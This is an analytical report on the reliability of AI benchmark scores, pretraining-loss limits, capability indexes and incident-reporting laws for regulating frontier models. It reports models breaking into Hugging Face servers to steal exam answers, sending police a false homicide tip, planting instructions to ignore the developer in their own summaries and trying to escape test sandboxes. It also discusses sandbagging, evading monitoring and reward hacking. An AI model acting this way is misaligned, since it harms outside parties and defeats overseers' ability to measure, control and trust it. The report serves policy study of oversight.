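On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent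 of these tasks. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. Other tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score about 84 percent. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

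OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its findings also count against its own model and a benchmark it had helped create.

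The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. The flawed tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, so nobody can correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by human engineers found 249. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

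The top model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The model may have passed others from memory or by a lucky guess. If a law had set its threshold at 80 percent, a regulator would have had no good way to tell whether the model had crossed it through skill.

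### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's score without using the test's questions by training it on similar material, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. Schools do much the same with practice papers.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of multistep math problems. They fitted this equation to the results:

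A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. c is the compute at which models start to do better than chance, and α is how quickly accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

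The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples before testing them on MMLU and about 600,000 math examples before GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' advantage was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

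Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave practice to only some copies of the older models, a similar-sized gap opened between those copies and the rest. Newer models had also shown no unfair advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, but one appeared when the researchers put the questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorized answers probably don't explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

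These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the cause of the gap is inferred, because most developers keep their training data secret. Still, a 19-point gap between models that perform equally well after the same practice could put them on opposite sides of most thresholds a regulator might choose.

For a law about danger, the higher score, measured after fine-tuning, may well be the right one. If a criminal could cheaply fine-tune a model and raise its score by 19 points, the score before fine-tuning understates the danger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning every model on the same material before comparing them. This takes a lot of computing, and for a specialized test, such as one on making a pathogen, enough suitable training material may not exist or may be too dangerous to collect.

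### Picking from many tries

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes by people who compare two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test versions privately and choose which ones to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7 percent. Such data can help a company train its models to suit the voters.

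The site's operators replied that they had made their policy on private testing public and that any developer could submit more versions. This reply addresses the charge of favoritism better than it addresses the statistical problem. Even if every developer may pick the best of 27 results, the winning score will tend to be too high unless someone retests the chosen version with fresh votes.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the developer runs the test ten times independently, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, at about 55.4 percent.

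| Independent tries | Expected error in the best score, 200 questions | Expected error in the best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |

A longer test helps a lot. On the short test, going from 10 tries to 50 adds only 2.6 points, so most of the benefit of retrying comes from the first few tries.

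Running one model repeatedly on the same questions usually gives a smaller error than this, because some questions are easy for it every time and others are hard. If the model had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the rest, the standard error between runs would be 2.8 points, and the best of ten scores would be about 4.4 points too high on average. If the ten tries are different versions of a model, some may really be better than others. The best score then reflects both skill and luck, and the published figure doesn't show how much of each.

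### When a developer wants a low score

The same arithmetic applies to the lowest of the ten scores, which is expected to be 5.4 points too low, at about 44.6 percent. On a test for danger, the developer may prefer to report that score.

Suppose legal duties begin at a score of 50 percent on a 200-question test of hacking knowledge, and a model's true accuracy is 55 percent. The model has about a 7 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent on a single try, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries.

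A developer can lower a model's score by trying less hard to elicit what the model can do. It might give the model one attempt, no tools and a short time limit, or count every refusal as a failure. A refusal shows that the model's safety training worked that time, but the model may still have the skill, and someone may later find a way around the training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats good elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do. Eriksson and colleagues point to research on sandbagging, in which people deliberately programmed models to do badly on tests. Models can also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

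Weak elicitation is hard to prove because a developer that made little effort can publish the same score as one that made a great effort with a less capable model. A company that ignores contamination when advertising a coding score can also cite it to dispute a hacking score high enough to trigger a legal duty, and it may be right that contamination inflated the score.

The code's comparison with a reference model also tempts developers to test the new model less thoroughly than the older one, which will make the new one seem no more capable. Because all the new model's scores must be no higher, it is hard to qualify by chance. If two models are equally able and the developer compares them once on each of five benchmarks with independent errors, the new one has roughly a 3 percent chance of scoring no higher on all five, before any margin of error. Those odds should discourage developers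 from relying on a single lucky attempt, but they also give an honest developer of an equally safe model a reason to run the tests again. Signatories must leave a safety margin for measurement error, though the code doesn't specify its size.

### Remedies and their limits

Keeping questions secret is the most direct defense against contamination. OpenAI favors benchmarks that experts write privately, and recommends passwords and canary strings for benchmarks posted online. A canary string is a unique piece of text in a benchmark's files that lets developers find those files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

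When an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record the secret questions. The Code of Practice forbids signatories from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of such tests without the evaluators' permission. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer that knows the test's format can train for it. Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. OpenAI's engineers discovered hundreds of broken tasks because they could read them, so a secret test that triggers legal duties needs inspectors who can read its tasks.

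Outside testing takes many of the choices away from the developer. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed new SWE-bench results because the benchmark's own team had tested the current models, using the same simple agent for each (*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison 2026). This makes the scores easier to compare, but a simple agent may suit some models better than others and probably doesn't show the best that any of them can do. A regulator may therefore have to run one test under equal conditions to rank models and another under the strongest conditions a misuser could create to assess danger.

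The code requires that outside evaluators have enough access, time and computing power, and gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search may go ahead without one, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Whoever pays the evaluators may also influence them.

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations since August 2, 2026. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, and the Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to advise on "embedded evaluations". Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers decide what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy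 that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

Developers could go further and file the whole protocol before testing, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The filing would fix the tasks, prompts, tools, attempts, grading and the rule for combining results, and a regulator could compare it with what the developer later did. A developer could still try several protocols in private and file the one whose result it liked. The rules would also have to allow changes during testing, for example if a developer discovers that a third of the tasks are broken, and require an explanation for each change.

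The code also sets a minimum for elicitation, because a filed protocol may not be demanding. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools it will probably have in use. They must also give evaluation teams the resources to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The standard leaves room for argument over which misusers to imitate and how much effort they would make. The Future of Life Institute has compared developers' reported methods with this standard, but a list of methods doesn't show how well a company used them.

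Outsiders can show that a low score understates a model's ability much more easily than the developer can show that it doesn't. If a university team gets 60 percent from a model whose developer reported 40 percent, the developer's figure was not the maximum. If the team also gets 40 percent, someone else may still get a higher score later. A regulator could therefore reward outsiders who beat the reported score under agreed conditions.

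To stop developers from choosing among benchmark results, a regulator could require them to report every complete run on versions close to release. The rule would need to define "close" before anyone has a reason to dispute the definition. Extending it to all versions could produce thousands of scores from a single training run, because developers test unfinished models constantly. An auditor might find missing tests in the same job logs used to check a compute count.

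Reporting every run would also make confidence bounds meaningful. For a danger test, the law could compare the threshold with the highest true rate reasonably consistent with the score, rather than with the score itself. To be 95 percent confident that a model's true rate is below 50 percent, a developer would need a score of at most about 44 percent on 200 questions, or about 48 percent on 2,000. Because a less precise test would require a lower score, developers would have a reason to run longer tests.

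That calculation assumes a single try. If a developer runs ten independent tries and reports only the lowest score, a bound that is wrong 5 percent of the time for one try can be wrong about 40 percent of the time. A regulator that knew about all ten could demand a stricter bound, which would require a score of about 41 percent on 200 questions. The code lists large samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs among the ways to show that a test is accurate, but signatories may use others.

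A confidence bound covers only random error. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, adding 2,000 more of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error caused by the broken tasks.

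## Pretraining loss and capability indexes as proposed limits

Much of the argument about compute thresholds took place after legislators had written them into law. In November and December 2026, AI developers and outside researchers argued about a different metric, pretraining loss, before any law used it. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested it as a basis for voluntary limits by companies, and within two weeks critics had described several ways around such a limit.

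### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting text after its first stage of training. The tester takes text that the model did not train on and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

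L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, L.

Suppose a model has seen the first word of "The cat sat down" and predicts the rest one word at a time, giving "cat" a probability of 0.2, "sat" 0.5 and "down" 0.8. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (1.61, 0.69 and 0.22), which is 0.84. The perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.32, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because a lower loss means better prediction, a limit on loss is a level that developers agree not to go below.

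### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern models can do comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should track how good the predictors are getting. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

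Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

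This would be an industry standard, with no legal force of its own. OpenAI employees said on social media that it was not yet a specific proposal, and Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

He did name four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. Losses are hard to compare across companies. They aren't tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, since a regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank's network. They leave out advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows the floor, the loss at which prediction can't improve any further.

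Pretraining loss is hard to compare across companies largely because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. Splitting the passage into 1,000 tokens gives a loss per token of 1.00, while splitting it into 1,300 gives 0.77. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.25 for both. The OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. Davidmanheim's complaint was that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

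OpenAI's own series may need the same correction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures don't account for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. It also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

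Testing models on private code makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Every company would then be tested on the same text, though they would still have to agree on how to run the test. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, for example, shows perplexity calculated under several rules for how much earlier text the model can see, and a model usually predicts better when it can see more.

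### Ranking models by loss

On December 4, Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

His evidence includes pairs of OpenAI models. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single scale of model ability built from many benchmark scores, come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The approximate losses come from a Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the index scores itself, the table also gives the scores and uncertainty ranges that Epoch AI published in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

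| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a ranking by loss puts it ahead, but it scores 12 points lower on the index. Epoch's index ranks both pairs in the same order, and the uncertainty ranges within each pair don't overlap.

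A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. No other limit would have corrected this, because any limit high enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5.

The way OpenAI built these models explains the result. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1 and o3 both started from GPT-4o's pretrained model, so their losses should be about the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that for GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by roughly another factor of ten. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. The additional training for o1 probably took far less compute and gained more points, although o1 also computes for longer before it answers.

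Loss still ranks some models correctly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked o1's kind of reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored higher. The measure seems to work only for models with similar training after pretraining. It fails in the same way for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

### Making a model look worse

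The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can raise the measured loss with almost no effort, and without weakening the model, by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

In a deliberately silly example, Larsen and colleagues say that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If the model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

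A less noticeable version would be enough to get around a limit. Suppose one in every thousand tokens of the test text contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. The negative natural logarithm of one in a billion is 20.7, so these tokens add about 0.02 to the average loss. That would raise a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and the difference is the full width of the window Pachocki worries about. An increase of 0.02 equals about seven weeks of progress at the pace since early 2026, or about 11 months at the earlier pace.

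An auditor who saw the loss token by token would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. Larsen and colleagues suggest that competent technical auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They think auditors might be able to detect gaming.

They are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting only the next token. It might use an unusual tokenizer, or add training data that worsens predictions on the test text in a way that further training can't easily undo. Any of these changes could have an ordinary engineering purpose, and the company knows its reasons better than an auditor does. Finance ministries have used the same discretion over methods, but here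 no manual lists the permitted ones.

Davidmanheim thinks the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, but concedes that a company could game it fairly trivially by sabotaging the result on a particular dataset. Keeping the test text secret would help against that, but not against the Z trick, which works on nearly any text. OpenAI's historical figures are also weak evidence of how reliable the metric would be under a limit, because until now developers have wanted their losses as low as possible.

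### What companies would do instead

Even an honest company would change its behavior in response to a limit. The third drawback Kaplan names is that if a rule restricts only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model's behavior drift from what people intend. If the environment that scores a model's attempts has a flaw, training can reward the model for exploiting it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this would be causal Goodhart, and the rule could also increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

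Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to make them much more capable. That training might produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and that AI could then probably build smarter ones despite the cap. So they think any lasting slowdown has to limit more than perplexity.

They also worry about what they call overhang. While a limit held, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in large pretraining runs. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that left the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They answer that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the delay did good.

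They analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI. They expect that people would notice egregious gaming and could then amend the standard, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

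That verdict depends partly on why they want a limit. They think AI development should slow down now, so they aren't much troubled that a loss figure isn't tied to any particular danger. This problem matters more to a legislator, who has to choose which models should carry legal duties.

Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a new model before developing stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier.

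### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known measure of overall ability. It rests on item response theory, a statistical method that testing specialists developed for comparing people who sat different exams. Epoch's version gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score is

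score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch uses software to find the values of C, D and α that best fit a whole table of scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50 percent and a model at 150 should score 73 percent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, the two models should score 95 and 98 percent, so that test barely separates them.

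*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, explains that a model's position can be calculated from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, so the table of scores can have gaps. New benchmarks can therefore replace old ones once the best models score close to 100 percent. Pretraining loss doesn't have that ceiling, and Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

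Because the benchmarks test the finished model, the index answers Kaplan's first objection. Whatever o3 gained from reinforcement learning shows up in its score.

Combining many benchmarks also limits how much a distorted score on any one of them can change the index. Suppose the model at 150 takes ten benchmarks like the one with a difficulty of 140, and its developer lowers its score on one from 73 to 62 percent. On that benchmark alone the model would look about 5 points less capable, but the index would fall by only about half a point. Averaging can't remove an error that the tests share, however. If the developer causes the same drop on all ten by giving the model too little time or too few tools, the index falls by the full 5 points. Contamination that raises scores on many benchmarks at once has the opposite effect.

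The scores also depend on Epoch's choice of scale. The current one fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while an earlier one put GPT-5 at 2.7. Since the software fits all the models and benchmarks together, adding new results can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. A rule that used a particular score as a limit would therefore also have to specify the version of the index.

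A law that uses a capability index would also have to specify which one. Anthropic's version includes the company's internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't run. The model o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and 146.8 on Epoch's, so a limit of 148 would cover it only if the law used Anthropic's. Both indexes also measure general ability, and a model with a middling score could still be unusually good at hacking.

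### Compute, loss and index compared

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing companies | Same unit, but counting rules differ | Needs shared text and a correction for tokens | Needs the same benchmarks and test settings |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts the compute, not the gain | Leaves it out | Includes the gain |
| Earliest figure | Forecast before training | During pretraining | Once the model can take the tests |
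| How to check it | Compare logs with bills and inventories | Rerun the test on the pretrained model | Retest the released model |
| Easiest distortion | Leave out jobs or pick a favorable method | Spoil the predictions of a few tokens | Test the model half-heartedly |

Loss takes by far the least computation of the three to recheck. Running a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, or under six hours on a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation. But the auditor needs the model as it was at the end of pretraining, which leading companies rarely release, and some proof that the product was built from it. Outsiders can recheck an index by testing the product itself, but only after the developer has trained it, which is too late for a limit meant to prevent its creation.

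The measures can also be used to check one another. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, and the same chart would help an auditor. If a developer had deliberately worsened its model's predictions, the loss would probably look too high for the compute used. A high index score with an ordinary loss would be much weaker grounds for suspicion, because legitimate reinforcement learning can also produce that result, as it did with o3.

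## Incident reports and the problem of missing ones

A regulator who doubts a compute total or a test score can ask for the evidence behind it. But when an incident goes unreported, the regulator often doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A developer that files no reports may have had no incidents, missed them, or decided that the law didn't cover them.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, according to summaries by the law firm O'Melveny and by Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). In one, the cause is someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights (its parameters), and in the other it is loss of control over the model. A third kind is actual harm from a "catastrophic risk",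 meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
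|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
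| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European definition is much wider, since a single serious injury to someone's health can qualify without any loss of control. The act requires only that developers report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harms. These periods start when they learn that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

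In Illinois, as Levi and colleagues explain, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. In California, a developer that is still investigating can more easily argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet. Both states require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

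In July 2026, a serious incident fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident. Models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers. The local news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. On August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

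Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposed definition, which covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would probably include the Hugging Face attack but miss an incident that Anthropic confirmed in October. One of Anthropic's models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which doesn't require bypassing any security.

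The definition of an incident therefore affects the count much as accounting rules affected Brazil's deficit. California announced further steps in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), promising mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Where an incident can drop out

Before an incident reaches a regulator, someone has to notice it, decide that it qualifies for reporting, get that decision approved within the company and write an adequate report. Even if each step passes 80 percent of the incidents that reach it, only 41 percent (0.8^4) get to the regulator.

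Detection can take months. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on October 8. That would probably have met California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, because the deadline runs from discovery, but it would have missed a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have penalized the company for taking more than four months to find the first application.

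A late search also works only if the records still exist. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days and began looking on September 25 could have gone back only to June 27, so it would have found the August applications but missed the one in May. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, but that doesn't help if a company deletes the underlying logs before it recognizes an incident. Keeping every transcript for years would create a privacy problem. A reasonable compromise might be to keep records of what agents did outside the company, such as the sites they contacted and the files they uploaded, for longer than records of customers' conversations.

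The next difficulty is deciding which incidents must be reported. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to 27 of its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. This looks like the deception that California's definition mentions, but the developer is the first to judge whether it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can decide in good faith that it does not, and never tell the state that it considered the question.

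The company then has to decide whether to disclose the incident. Under a procedure that OpenAI announced with the six incidents, any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, mostly ones involving other organizations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership. This is better than having no procedure, but everyone who decides works for the company that disclosure would embarrass.

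An incident report can be very short. Illinois's law requires a developer to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's requirements are similar. A developer could meet these requirements and still leave out the detail an investigator would most want.

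Even a complete report may not reach the public. California's SB 53, as published on the legal site CounselStack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a report may describe an unfixed security hole. But outsiders who know about an incident can't check whether the developer reported it, or reported it accurately.

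### What a count can mean

No public total of reports under these laws seems to exist yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information every year starting in 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January, so those states have no counts to publish.

Companies are investigating far more events than any of these laws is likely to capture. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts to get around safeguards, as well as tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Someone could honestly say that the same few months had tens of thousands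 of incidents, a few dozen serious ones, or none that California's law required anyone to report.

The total number of incidents also depends on how much a company tests. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure testing environment in 1.5 percent of runs in an experiment where it couldn't otherwise finish the task. At that rate, a company that did 10,000 runs would record about 150 attempts, and one that did 100,000 would record about 1,500. A simple count would make the second company look ten times worse, even though its model behaved identically and it had searched harder for problems.

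Reported incidents can rise even as actual incidents fall. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year and reports 10 of them. The next year it has 60 and reports 30. The reported figure has tripled while the real one has fallen by 40 percent. Disclosure dates can also mislead. OpenAI's six incidents all became public in September 2026, but the earliest had happened the previous October, so a chart by date of disclosure would show a more sudden increase than a chart by date of occurrence. Regulators should probably publish counts by both dates, along with a measure of how much testing or use each company's models received.

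Low counts are harder to interpret because they can leave out many cases, as happens with workplace injuries. American employers keep logs of injuries and illnesses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys those logs to estimate a national total. Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, compared the survey's Michigan data with other sources, such as workers' compensation claims. The national system missed 61 percent of the cases they could find, and an estimated 68 percent when they included cases missing from every source.

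Some of that gap comes from differences in what each source covers, but pressure on workers and doctors also contributes. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. More than two thirds had seen workers who feared discipline if they reported an injury. More than a third had felt pressure to give a worker less treatment than the injury needed, because employers generally don't have to record an injury that needs only first aid. The company's log could therefore comply with the rules even though a worker didn't get proper care.

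Incidents can go unreported even when the rule has a clear definition and a short deadline. Since 2015, most American employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, within 24 hours when a work injury puts someone in hospital. OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year, but thought that perhaps half or more of such injuries were still going unreported, based partly on comparing the reports with compensation claims.

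### Estimating what is missing

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many appear on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

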